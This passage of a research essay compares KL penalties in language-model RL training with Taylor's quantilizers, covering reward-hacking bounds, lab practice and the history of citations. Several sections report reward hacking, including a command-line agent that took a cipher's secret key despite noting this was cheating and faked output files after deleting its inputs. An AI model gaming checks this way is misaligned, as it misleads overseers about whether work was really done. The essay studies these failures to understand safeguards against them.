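For chatbots, comparing actions is the same as comparing occupancy because the task is a single answer. The ordinary KL penalty prevented nearly all the damage in that task, and the additional benefit of chi-squared was smaller than the variation between KL runs. In the glucose and pandemic tasks, a KL penalty on actions avoided disaster but brought no real improvement over the base policy. A KL penalty on occupancy did much better in the glucose task, scoring −48.9, so most of the improvement there came from measuring the whole task rather than from replacing KL.

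This is the clearest evidence that a KL penalty can limit the harm from a flawed reward. But the researchers chose each penalty's strength by looking at the true reward, which a developer can't do.

### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trained policies against an imaginary adversary. The adversary picks the worst true reward that still has a correlation of ρ with the proxy, and the policy maximizes what it earns under that choice. The worst case has an exact formula:

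true gain = ρ · proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) · √( χ² − (proxy gain)² )

This bound differs from the earlier one only in the subtraction inside the last square root. Some of a policy's movement away from the base is needed to produce its proxy gain, and the adversary can exploit only the rest. For the quantilizer with q = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, the subtraction raises the guaranteed true gain from 0.33 to 0.39 standard deviations.

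The researchers tested this method in the same five environments. It had better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and was competitive on the true reward. Its worst-case advantage comes partly from training its policies on the same worst-case measure that the researchers used to compare the methods.

Their other finding, which matters more in practice, is that the original version of the chi-squared method undertrained the separate network it uses to estimate density ratios. Its policies still entered situations that the base policy never reached, where the ratio should be infinite. Training the network for longer greatly reduced this. However, Liu, Sun and Zheng excluded trajectories that entered such situations when calculating worst-case rewards and reported their frequency separately, so a policy could have a good worst-case score even if it sometimes did something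 entirely new.

A quantilizer that samples from its reference policy avoids this problem, as does best-of-n, because both can return only outputs that the reference policy produced.

### Limits on selection

Researchers can also limit optimization when a model answers, without training it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) proves that as n increases in best-of-n, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses only once. If it first rises and later falls, there is a single best n.

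Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. When rewards are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the minimum possible for the same average reward. Developers can therefore match the ideal KL-penalized policy almost exactly without reinforcement learning.

A third method, soft best-of-n, draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is the output's proxy reward. It caps every density ratio at n, as best-of-n does, while λ controls how strongly it favours high scores. In one test, the researchers reversed the relation between proxy and true reward for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. For n above about 50, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. A flaw this common would also affect a quantilizer, since with q = 0.1 half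 its outputs would come from the affected 5%.

The method for choosing n or λ requires some true rewards for calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger but more expensive judge. Choosing Taylor's q doesn't require true rewards, but it does require an estimate of how much hidden harm the reference policy causes.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that limits on a whole distribution are too conservative, because they penalize unusual good answers as much as unusual bad ones. They instead lower the score of each answer that looks unfamiliar. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and treat its prediction error as a sign that the reward may be unreliable.

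The researchers drew up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter model and checked whether the selected answer was correct. Each table cell gives the highest accuracy at any number of draws, followed by the accuracy at 512 draws.

| Benchmark | Reward score alone | Reward score with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
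| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Best-of-512 has a divergence of at most 5.24 nats and caps every density ratio at 512, but neither limit prevented the collapse on BigBench-Hard. The last column shows that on two benchmarks the best method ignored the reward score and chose the most familiar-looking answer. When a score is this poor, the main problem is using it at all, and a better-shaped limit would help only a little. Unlike most of the gold scores above, correctness on these benchmarks isn't judged by another model.

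### A direct comparison at equal divergence

No published experiment appears to compare a quantilizer and a KL penalty on a language model at the same KL divergence. Carey tested quantilizers but no KL penalty, and Laidlaw and colleagues tested KL penalties but no quantilizer. All the agents in the silent-teacher experiment had KL limits, and the tests of reward-model tails measured scores without training any policy.

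Much of the comparison would need no training. Khalaf and colleagues used a dataset of 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, already scored by a gold reward model. For a quantilizer with q = 0.1, a researcher would average the gold scores of the 1,260 responses with the highest proxy rewards for each prompt. For the KL solution, they would average the gold scores of all the responses, weighted by exp(r/β), and adjust β for each prompt until the divergence matched the quantilizer's 2.30 nats. A second comparison could match the largest density ratios instead, since the choice of measure can decide which method looks better.

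Planting a flaw in a reward model would add little, because we can calculate the result, as in the earlier example with one flawed output in 1,000. Nobody knows how often real reward models have such flaws, so the experiment should use many reward models of different quality and look for cases where the gold score collapses only among the very highest proxy rewards.

The last stage would compare a model trained by PPO, with β adjusted to reach a KL divergence of 2.30 nats, with a model trained to imitate the top 10% of the reference model's responses. People should judge a sample of the outputs, in case either model has learned to exploit errors in the gold judge. If the two models did equally well even with poor reward models, the KL penalty could reasonably be called a quantilizer for practical purposes. If the PPO model did worse as the reward models got worse, but the first stage showed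 no such difference, the cause would be the training, not the penalty's formula.

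## How laboratories use the penalty today

Nobody appears to have published that comparison, but developers decide each time they train a model whether a KL penalty is worth using. Their settings and stated reasons are evidence of what it does for them.

According to Lambert, whether developers use the KL penalty depends on where the reward comes from. The penalty remains standard in RLHF, where the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences. The reference policy is usually the instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. Reasoning models also train on problems that a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code with unit tests, and receive a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Many developers dropped the KL penalty from this training. When they began training models to use tools over many steps, they added different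 limits, on how far a model may drift from the copy of itself that wrote the training samples.

Most of the evidence comes from groups that release their models' weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the KL settings of their current models, so outsiders can't tell whether they follow the same pattern. Reports on open-weight models have gaps too, and Lambert warns that a team may use a technique without mentioning it.

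### Reasoning models that kept the penalty

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of the first open reasoning models. An initial version, R1-Zero, learned by reinforcement learning alone from a pretrained model, with a KL coefficient of 0.001. Every 400 steps, the researchers replaced the reference policy with the latest policy. The run lasted 10,400 steps, so by the end the penalty was pulling the model towards the policy from step 10,000. During the run, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

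At a coefficient of 0.001, one unit of reward offsets 1,000 nats of divergence. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, further weakens the penalty relative to the reward. It samples a group of answers to each problem, here 16, and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For pass-or-fail rewards, this division widens the gap between right and wrong answers by a factor of about two or more.

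GRPO also computes the penalty in an unusual way. Liu and colleagues compared how strongly different implementations of the KL penalty push back when an output becomes likelier than it was under the reference policy. The true KL penalty pushes back in proportion to the logarithm of the density ratio. GRPO's version pushes back in proportion to 1 − 1/ratio, which never exceeds 1.

| Density ratio | Push from the true KL penalty | Push from GRPO's version |
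|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.999999 |

Liu and colleagues call GRPO's version a biased approximation. When the samples come from the new policy, its average gradient exactly equals the gradient of KL(reference policy, new policy), which has the two policies in the opposite order from the usual penalty. The constant 1 has no effect on average, because the probabilities must still add up to 1. Averaging the remaining term, −1/ratio, over the new policy's outputs is the same as averaging −1 over the reference policy's outputs, which gives this gradient.

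The order of the two policies in the KL divergence matters most for rare outputs. Raising an output's probability from one in a million to 50% takes 6.2 nats in the usual order and 0.69 in the swapped order. The swapped figure would still be 0.69 if the output had been a billion times rarer. With a limit of 0.1 nats in the swapped order, 9.5% of a policy's outputs could be ones the reference policy never produces. A larger coefficient would therefore not have made GRPO's penalty resemble a quantilizer.

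ProRL, a 2025 method for long reasoning runs, also keeps a KL term and periodically resets the reference policy. According to Liu and colleagues, the resets solved the performance problem that had led others to drop the term, and the term prevented overfitting and kept long runs stable. The gradient of ProRL's KL term matches that of the true KL penalty. The runs in *Scaling Up RL* used a KL coefficient of 0.0001, a tenth of DeepSeek's.

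Another reason to keep the penalty is to stop a model from forgetting. *APO* (2025) compares training with and without it for models that reason about images. Without the penalty, a model did better on reasoning tasks for most of the training steps, but its reasoning gradually got worse as it lost earlier knowledge. With the penalty, it did worse on reasoning but consistently better on general benchmarks. The paper's method varies the penalty with the difficulty of the question and relaxes it on the hardest questions.

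Lambert cites Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that how much a model forgets old tasks closely tracks its KL divergence from the initial model, measured on the new task. They also found that reinforcement learning tends to reach solutions close to the initial model even without a penalty, because the model learns from its own outputs. A model trained with β set to zero therefore won't necessarily drift without limit, though a small divergence is weak evidence about rare outputs.

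### Recipes that dropped it

*DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training reasoning models, leaves out the KL term. The paper explains that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from the initial model, but a model learning long reasoning can move far from its starting point, so the restriction is "not necessary". Someone who saw the penalty as a safeguard would treat large movement as a reason to keep it. The paper's argument makes sense only if the movement is desirable and the score is trustworthy.

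*GLM-5* (2026), a report on an open-weight Chinese model, says the model's developers removed the KL term from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement".

The best evidence of the trade-off is in *Tmax* (2026), for which Ivison, Yin and colleagues trained agents to carry out tasks through a computer's command line. Their runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward overall. They set β to zero and tried to stabilize training in other ways, including higher numerical precision in the model's last layer and larger groups of samples. Lambert, a co-author, notes that the training library they used currently has a fixed β of 0.05, so the developers of one library can choose different settings for different jobs.

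Lambert also reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, without a KL penalty or a reference policy. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi (2026). *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a loss named after Kimi that measures each update's divergence from the current policy, so the loss doesn't keep the model close to where it started.

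| Recipe | Training task | KL coefficient | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Reasoning | 0.001 | Latest policy, replaced every 400 steps |
| ProRL | Reasoning | Above zero | Reset periodically |
| *DAPO* | Reasoning | 0 | None |
| *GLM-5* | Reasoning | 0 | None |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | Tool use | 0 | None |
| Ivison and colleagues | Command-line tasks | 0 | None |

*Terminal-RSI* (2026), a newer recipe for command-line agents, also omits the KL penalty. Its appendix derives the exponential formula for the ideal KL-penalized policy but notes that the formula doesn't describe the objective used in training. Neither the formula nor the β-dependent bounds on density ratios from earlier sections apply to models trained with β = 0.

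GLM-5's developers did use a KL divergence in the last stage of training, but to recover skills the model had learned early and lost in later stages. They rewarded the model at each token by the logarithm of the ratio of an earlier checkpoint's probability for that token to the model's own. The checkpoints came from earlier stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Averaged over the model's outputs, this reward is minus the KL divergence from the checkpoint, so minimizing that divergence was the whole objective.

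### Limits on drift from the sampling policy

Training an agent usually involves two copies of the model, one that writes samples using software built for speed and one that learns from them. The copies can assign different probabilities to the same token because their software rounds numbers differently, or because the learning copy was updated while a long task was still running. Learning from samples that the current model would not have produced can make training collapse. In pilot runs, Ivison and colleagues saw no instability with fewer than five turns, but instability grew after ten, and their tasks often took more than 20.

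Developers respond by ignoring tokens for which the two copies' probabilities differ too much. GLM-5's filter, IcePop, divides the learning copy's probability for a token by the sampling copy's and ignores the token if the ratio falls outside 0.5 to 2. Ivison and colleagues used DPPO, which ignores tokens for which the two probabilities differ by more than 0.1.

| Sampling copy | Learning copy | Ratio | Difference | IcePop | DPPO |
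|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.05 | keeps | keeps |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.15 | ignores | ignores |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.0009 | ignores | keeps |

DPPO's measure is a simple form of total variation distance. Lambert explains that it is appealing because ratios of very small probabilities fluctuate, while differences between them stay stable. This makes it a sensible choice for keeping training steady, but as a safeguard it has the weakness with rare outputs that Cohen and colleagues identified.

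Like PPO's clip, neither filter measures change from a fixed policy, so neither limits the total change. In Ivison and colleagues' runs, the sampling copy was never more than four steps behind during 500 steps of training.

*Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) shows that this kind of drift reveals little about what a model has learned. Agents trained on a search task by several methods all ended with a KL divergence from the sampling policy of about 0.0033 to 0.0038 nats, but their rewards ranged from 0.275 to 0.337. One method matched the best on divergence but had moved much less during training and earned a lower reward. *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests PPO's clip, IcePop and filters based on total variation and KL as alternatives within one algorithm, which fits their role as numerical tools. When Lambert writes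 that regularization is coming back into fashion, he means tools like these, which don't replace the protection that a fixed reference policy could give.

### Faster learning or more trustworthy rewards

Developers may have dropped the penalty because it slowed learning, which would suggest that they had kept it for performance. Or they may have dropped it because a program that checks outputs is harder to exploit than a reward model. In that case, the penalty was a safeguard, and they removed it where they thought it was no longer needed.

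The reasons they gave mostly support the first explanation. GLM-5's developers wanted faster improvement, and Ivison and colleagues wanted higher reward. The arguments in ProRL and APO for keeping the penalty concern stability, overfitting and lost skills. None of these papers presents the KL term as a limit on how hard a model should pursue its goal.

The second explanation fits the overall pattern, and Lambert endorses it. He writes that the KL penalty plays a smaller role because checkable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization. DeepSeek and DAPO's developers were worried about flawed proxies, and they dealt with the danger by changing the reward. Both chose rule-based rewards for reasoning because models learn to exploit reward models. But DAPO doesn't mention this change in its argument for removing the KL term.

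In its final stage of training, DeepSeek added learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety. It kept most of its earlier settings rather than strengthening the KL penalty, and used these rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. This suggests that the KL penalty was not its main protection against a flawed proxy. Limiting the number of steps is early stopping, which had the same effect on true quality as the KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

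Some developers have also removed the penalty on tasks where no program checks the answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues removed it while using language-model judges, and their policies learned to exploit the judges. GLM-5's reasoning rewards also came partly from judge models, although each gave only a pass or a fail. GLM-5's developers later trained it on general conversation with a mix of rules, reward models and language-model judges, so that each might offset the others' weaknesses. The report describes this mix as the defence against exploitation and doesn't give a KL coefficient for this stage.

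### Checkable rewards can still be wrong

An automatic test can run correctly and still measure the wrong thing. Ivison and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to audit the 14,601 command-line tasks they had generated for training. The audit flagged 76.4% as having checks too weak to ensure a correct solution, and another 10.9% as giving away the answer or the tests at the start. They then repaired most of the faulty tasks and discarded the rest. Their comparison with a small KL penalty comes from an earlier version of the paper, which used about 14,600 tasks and mentions no such repairs. So they seem to have judged the penalty not worth using at a time when many of the rewards were easy to earn by cheating.

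The audit relied on one model's judgments, and a weak check doesn't show that the trained model exploited it. But a light inspection of their 9-billion-parameter agent on a separate benchmark found two clear cases of cheating. In one, the agent was asked to break a cipher and imported the secret key from the cipher's code. It wrote in its reasoning that this was cheating, then submitted the solution anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand. The benchmark's checks were strict enough that both attempts scored zero.

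These cases suggest that even checkable rewards need protection. They don't show that a KL penalty would have helped, since with pass-or-fail rewards even the ideal KL-penalized policy has the same ratio of honest to dishonest passes on each task as the reference policy.

The penalty could matter most on tasks that the model can't solve honestly. In Ivison and colleagues' training, about 40% of the sampled tasks gave no reward for any attempt, so on some of them cheating may have been the only way to pass. Suppose the reference policy never solves such a task but cheats successfully one time in a million. With a true KL penalty over the whole attempt, the ideal policy depends heavily on β:

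| Policy | Chance of cheating |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.0001% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.001% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 2.2% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 99.8% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.001 | almost 100% |

A penalty as weak as DeepSeek's, even in its ideal form, would not have prevented this cheating. Removing it would have meant losing some stability and perhaps some general skill, but very little protection against a flawed check.

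### Whether anyone noticed the change

The LessWrong commenter thought that the field had arrived at quantilization by accident. Safety gained that way is fragile, because people who don't know that something is protecting them may remove it for an unrelated reason and not notice that the protection is gone.

Developers removed the penalty from much of their reasoning and agent training, mostly to improve performance, and their reports don't discuss whether removing it might make rare and harmful outputs more likely. Ivison and colleagues compared reward and stability with and without the penalty, but didn't report whether the penalty changed how often the agent cheated.

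Developers who removed the penalty did so deliberately. The DAPO paper devotes a section to the decision, and both DeepSeek and DAPO's developers had considered how rewards could be exploited and changed them accordingly. In RLHF, where reward models are still easy to exploit, most developers have kept the penalty.

The prediction fits GRPO better than it fits the cases where laboratories openly removed the penalty. DeepSeek kept a term labelled as a KL penalty, but its gradient no longer restrained rare outputs the way the usual penalty does. Liu and colleagues argue that developers chose this version because they thought it estimated the size of the divergence well, without checking how it would affect training.

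## Who knew of quantilizers and who received credit

Taylor described quantilizers in 2015. Four years later, OpenAI researchers trained language models with a KL penalty, which has a similar effect, and didn't cite her. Anyone who thinks the two ideas are the same may suspect the researchers took hers without credit.

That charge is true only if the researchers knew of her idea, their method depended on it, and they left out the source. A researcher can know of an idea and never use it, or leave out a source that contributed nothing. Whether the method depended on her idea is the hardest part to check, because documents record what people read and cited better than they record what gave them an idea.

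### What the OpenAI researchers knew

Two of the eight people who wrote the 2019 paper, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, had already co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which describes research problems about accidents in machine learning. It cites Taylor's quantilizers paper as forthcoming and thanks her for helpful discussions. John Schulman, who later worked on InstructGPT, also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*.

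So Amodei and Christiano had ample opportunity to learn of quantilizers, though a co-author may not have read every reference. The citation is one of five to MIRI's work, all in a single sentence. Amodei and colleagues say that MIRI had studied safety at a "more philosophical level" and had not focused much on modern machine learning. They never discuss quantilizers, and the word appears in their paper only in the title of Taylor's paper.

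They also made their own suggestions, which are similar to hers. To limit side effects, they proposed giving an agent a limited "budget" of impact, or starting from a policy known to be safe but not very good and improving it. To make exploration safer, they proposed learning a baseline policy from human demonstrations and limiting how far the agent explores away from it, which is close to how InstructGPT was trained six years later.

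None of these passages mentions Taylor. Amodei and colleagues pointed to older work in control theory for the suggestion about improving a safe policy, such as reachability analysis, in which a system may perform as well as it can as long as a cautious controller could always bring it back to safety.

### The exchange under Taylor's post

Taylor's post on the cost guarantee is dated 28 September 2015 on LessWrong and has three comments, which form one short conversation about how to build a quantilizer.

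The commenter objected that no practical algorithm seemed able to satisfy Taylor's condition, which has to hold for every possible cost function. They suggested requiring it only for cost functions that a model could learn. Gradient descent would train a network to find a cost that the agent incurs too often, and at the same time train the agent to avoid it. The commenter thought this was much closer to what people did in practice, and called it a sensible adjustment to apprenticeship learning, in which a system learns a task from demonstrations.

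Someone, apparently Taylor, replied that a developer can draw many samples and evaluate them if q isn't too low, and suggested a betting game between two systems, like one in the commenter's "post on mimicry". The commenter answered that the game was what they had meant, and that sampling would be too slow in the case they cared about, where the AI has to search for good actions.

The commenter was probably Christiano, who was publishing essays on mimicry and other subjects on a blog called AI Control in 2015. The case that he knew of quantilizers doesn't depend on this, because *Concrete Problems*, which he co-wrote the next year, cites them. But if he was the commenter, the exchange shows much closer knowledge than a citation in a co-written paper does, because the commenter understood the theorem and wanted to make it practical.

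The game is worth working through, because it shows what a trainable quantilizer looked like to people who set out to design one. Suppose q = 0.1. A coin toss decides whether a bettor sees an action from the agent or one from the reference policy. The bettor may then bet that the action came from the agent, winning $1 if this is right and losing $10 if it is wrong. The expected gain per round from betting whenever action a appears is

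½ · ( P(a) − 10 · Q(a) )

where P is the agent's policy and Q is the reference policy. This is positive only if the agent has made the action more than ten times as likely.

| Action | Reference policy | Agent | Density ratio | Bettor's gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trade | 5% | 40% | 8 | −$0.05 |
| Unusual trade | 1% | 15% | 15 | +$0.025 |
| Market crash | 0.0001% | 1% | 10,000 | +$0.005 |

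If the agent loses whatever the bettor wins, it learns to leave no profitable bets, so no density ratio exceeds Taylor's cap of 10. A rule for which actions to bet on is itself a cost function that equals 1 for those actions and 0 for the rest. This is why the commenter added that the game covers only learnable cost functions.

The last row shows what that restriction gives up. The bettor would see a crash about once in 200 rounds and gain half a cent per round by spotting it. If the agent crashed the market one time in 10,000, still a hundred times as often as the reference policy, the bettor would see a crash once in 20,000 rounds, and a network might never learn to bet on something so rare.

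Developers can compute a KL penalty without a bettor if they know how likely each output is under the reference policy. A language model provides that probability for any text. Taylor's usual reference policy was human behaviour, for which developers have examples but no probabilities, so something like the bettor has to estimate the density ratio. Two people tried to design a trainable quantilizer in 2015 and arrived at a game between two systems, and neither mentioned a KL penalty.

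If the commenter was Christiano, the exchange makes it more likely that he knew the idea but less likely that the 2019 penalty came from it. It can't exclude a subtler influence, because someone who has thought hard about quantilizers might find a penalty on drift more attractive four years later without remembering why. Ziegler and colleagues also ran into the situation that the commenter had described. At large divergences, it was impractical to estimate the best possible policy by sampling, while trained policies went on earning higher rewards. But when Christiano later explained why he valued the penalty, he talked about exploration and about letting the reward model keep up.

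### Who cited whom

The two OpenAI papers that established the KL penalty for training on human preferences, by Ziegler and colleagues and by Stiennon and colleagues, matter most for the charge. Others could take the method from those two, so the reference lists in later developers' papers are poor evidence about where it came from.

| Work | Cites Taylor's quantilizers paper | Treatment of the idea |
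|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Yes | Lists her paper with MIRI's other work |
| Jaques and colleagues, music and molecules | Not in its account of related work | Derives the penalty from KL control |
| Carey, 2019 | Yes | Tests quantilizers |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | No | Follows Jaques |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | No | Follows Jaques |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Calls quantilization closely related |

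The 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues left out Taylor, but it also did not cite Todorov or Kappen, whose work on KL control is where the penalty came from. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that they were following two papers by Jaques, and they gave no source for the exponential formula for the best policy.

Jaques and colleagues had been more thorough. They named the branch of control theory they were using and the two algorithms they had adapted, Ψ-learning and G-learning. They explained that these algorithms had other purposes and had not been used to improve a network already trained on data. They derived each step from control theory to a penalty for leaving a trained model, and none of the steps requires a quantilizer.

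Jaques and several of her co-authors worked at Google Brain, as did Amodei and Olah when they wrote *Concrete Problems*, so a colleague could have told Jaques's team about Taylor's paper. But KL control already explains everything that such a conversation would explain.

### The cross-entropy method

Taylor had predecessors too. The cross-entropy method, a way of searching for good solutions, was well established before she wrote. It draws a sample of proposals from a probability distribution, scores them, keeps a fixed percentage with the highest scores, shifts the distribution towards those, and repeats. If it stopped after one round and returned one of the proposals it had kept, it would be an approximate quantilizer.

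Repetition gives it the opposite purpose. The target rises with each round because the percentages multiply, as they do when quantilizers are applied in stages. The first distribution is only a starting point, so nobody has to trust it.

*The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) shows that when scores are noisy, keeping the top-scoring percentage doesn't maximize the average score. This method can favour risky actions that scored well by luck, and so can a model asked for outputs with high observed rewards. Taylor's quantilizer avoids this because it ranks actions by expected score.

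Taylor's September 2015 post mentions neither the cross-entropy method nor KL control. It credits two earlier forum posts, one about learning a concept from positive examples alone and one about an AI that serves as an adviser. People cite less in forum posts than in papers, so the omissions are weak evidence about what she had read. The cross-entropy method had already used the step of sampling and keeping the top fraction, but resemblance alone doesn't mean she should have credited it. She added a trusted starting distribution, a reason to stop after one round, and a proof of what stopping achieves.

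### Borrowing, independent invention or common ancestry

A researcher who adapted a quantilizer without crediting it would probably have kept a feature specific to quantilizers, such as a cutoff, a cap on density ratios or a bound on hidden costs. The 2019 method has none of these. Its closest feature is the controller that steers training towards a chosen divergence, which Ziegler and colleagues added to make their runs comparable.

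If the KL penalty had been borrowed from quantilizers, its stated origin in KL control would also be a cover story, added later to justify the method. This is very unlikely because Todorov's and Kappen's work on KL control predates Taylor's on quantilizers, and Jaques and colleagues published their version before OpenAI used it.

Independent invention fits better. In 1961 the sociologist Robert K. Merton argued that several people normally make the same scientific discovery separately, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. He called these cases multiples. He thought that even discoveries that seem to be one person's work often turn out to be multiples in which the others were slower or gave up when they heard of the discovery.

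Taylor and Jaques's group started from different problems, used different tools and described their results differently, as we would expect if they worked independently. Taylor started from an agent that might do enormous harm in ways its score didn't measure, and she looked for the best policy under a worst-case bound. Jaques's group wanted networks to compose better melodies without forgetting what they had learned from real ones, and they used an existing theory of control. Independent invention also explains why the formulas differ, which would be odd if one group had copied the other.

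Independence in Merton's sense also requires that neither inventor learned of the other's work. Nothing suggests that Jaques knew of quantilizers. Amodei and Christiano did know of them, but they didn't invent the KL penalty, which they acknowledged taking from Jaques.

If both lines descended from the same earlier work, we would expect them to share citations, but Taylor's post and Jaques's account of related work share none. Both compare probability distributions, but this is too common in statistics to suggest a shared source. The older control theory that Amodei and colleagues cited is a more specific candidate, because it already contained the idea of improving on a trusted policy while keeping a way back to it. However, there is no evidence that either Taylor or Jaques started there.

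A missing citation can also have an innocent cause: an idea can become so familiar that people use it without naming its source, and eventually without knowing that it had one. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation." For example, few people who draw a bell curve cite Gauss. If this had happened to quantilizers, early users would have cited Taylor, and later ones would have stopped as the idea became common knowledge.

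KL control fits that description well. Jaques cited Todorov and Kappen, and two years later Ziegler and colleagues cited only Jaques and treated the formula as common knowledge. Quantilizers don't fit it, because they never became common knowledge. In February 2019, Carey called the idea one of the best innovations in AI safety so far in *When to use quantilization*, but said the field had given it little attention. LessWrong's page on quantilizers lists only six posts up to that date, two of them by Taylor, and eleven from July 2022 onwards, when RLHF was already in use.

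The place of publication can't have helped Taylor's paper get noticed. MIRI announced that she would present it at a workshop of AAAI, a large association for AI research. The workshop, *AI, Ethics, and Society*, also had papers on human-like morality for robots and on teaching ethics with "The Machine Stops", a science-fiction story. Jaques and colleagues published their paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, where a researcher looking for ways to fine-tune a network would be far more likely to find it.

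The evidence therefore supports the view that Taylor and Jaques developed their ideas independently and that OpenAI openly built on Jaques's work. The documents support the claim that at least two of the people involved knew of quantilizers, and they confirm that quantilizers were not credited. They don't support the claim that the KL penalty was derived from quantilizers, and without that, the omission isn't uncredited adoption.

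### What Taylor is owed

Someone who values Taylor's work might reply that her contribution was the theorem and the argument that a quantilizer is safe because no hidden cost can grow by more than a factor of 1/q, not the advice to stay near a safe policy. On this view, RLHF used neither the theorem nor the argument, so its developers had nothing to credit. The LessWrong commenter who thought the resemblance was beside the point held much the same position.

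The reply settles the question of adoption, but researchers also cite work they didn't use so that readers can find related ideas. On that ground, the case against the 2019 paper is somewhat stronger. Ziegler and colleagues presented their work partly as a step towards AI safety, and in that context they cited amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling. Some of them had helped propose the first two. One sentence about quantilizers would have told readers that another way to limit drift came with a guarantee the KL penalty lacked.

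That is a fair but minor complaint. The paper was about getting language models to learn from human judgements, and it gave plain reasons for the penalty that were unrelated to worst-case harm. The omission in *Concrete Problems* is more surprising. That paper was about safety, was written after conversations with Taylor, and proposed limits on how far an agent should move from a trusted baseline. It listed her paper as reference 154, but a reader who wanted to know who else had worked on such limits would have had to guess from the title.

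Whether people should cite Taylor also depends on what they claim for the KL penalty. An engineer who uses it to keep text readable doesn't need to, but someone who says that RLHF is safer because it optimizes a trusted distribution by a bounded amount is making her argument and should cite her for it. They should also say that her bound doesn't carry over to a KL penalty without further assumptions about how rare and how bad the worst outcomes are.

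### How ideas move between safety research and machine learning

Another idea in the 2019 paper, training a reward model on human comparisons, had a different history. Ziegler and colleagues were following a 2017 paper that Christiano led and Amodei co-wrote. Christiano and Amodei had already suggested in *Concrete Problems* that a system could learn to predict a reward it seldom sees. They built such a system for the 2017 paper, then brought the approach to language models themselves, with the earlier work cited at each step.

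Quantilizers had some of the same advantages. People who later developed RLHF knew about them, and one of them had probably tried to work out how to train a quantilizer. But Taylor had offered a theorem about an ideal agent, without a working system. When Ziegler and colleagues needed to stop a model from drifting into nonsense, Jaques had a method that already worked on neural networks and needed only the probabilities that a language model computes anyway.

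This suggests that machine-learning researchers adopt methods they can run more readily than they adopt guarantees, and that they may not adopt a guarantee even when they have heard of it. One case can't show how common this is, especially one that people noticed because the two formulas look alike. A proper study would list safety proposals from around 2015, including those that resemble nothing in current use, and trace what happened to each.

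Such a study would also need interviews, because reference lists miss most of what researchers tell one another. Amodei and colleagues thanked 20 people for helpful discussions, including Geoffrey Irving, who later co-wrote the 2019 paper, and Taylor. The acknowledgements don't record what they discussed.
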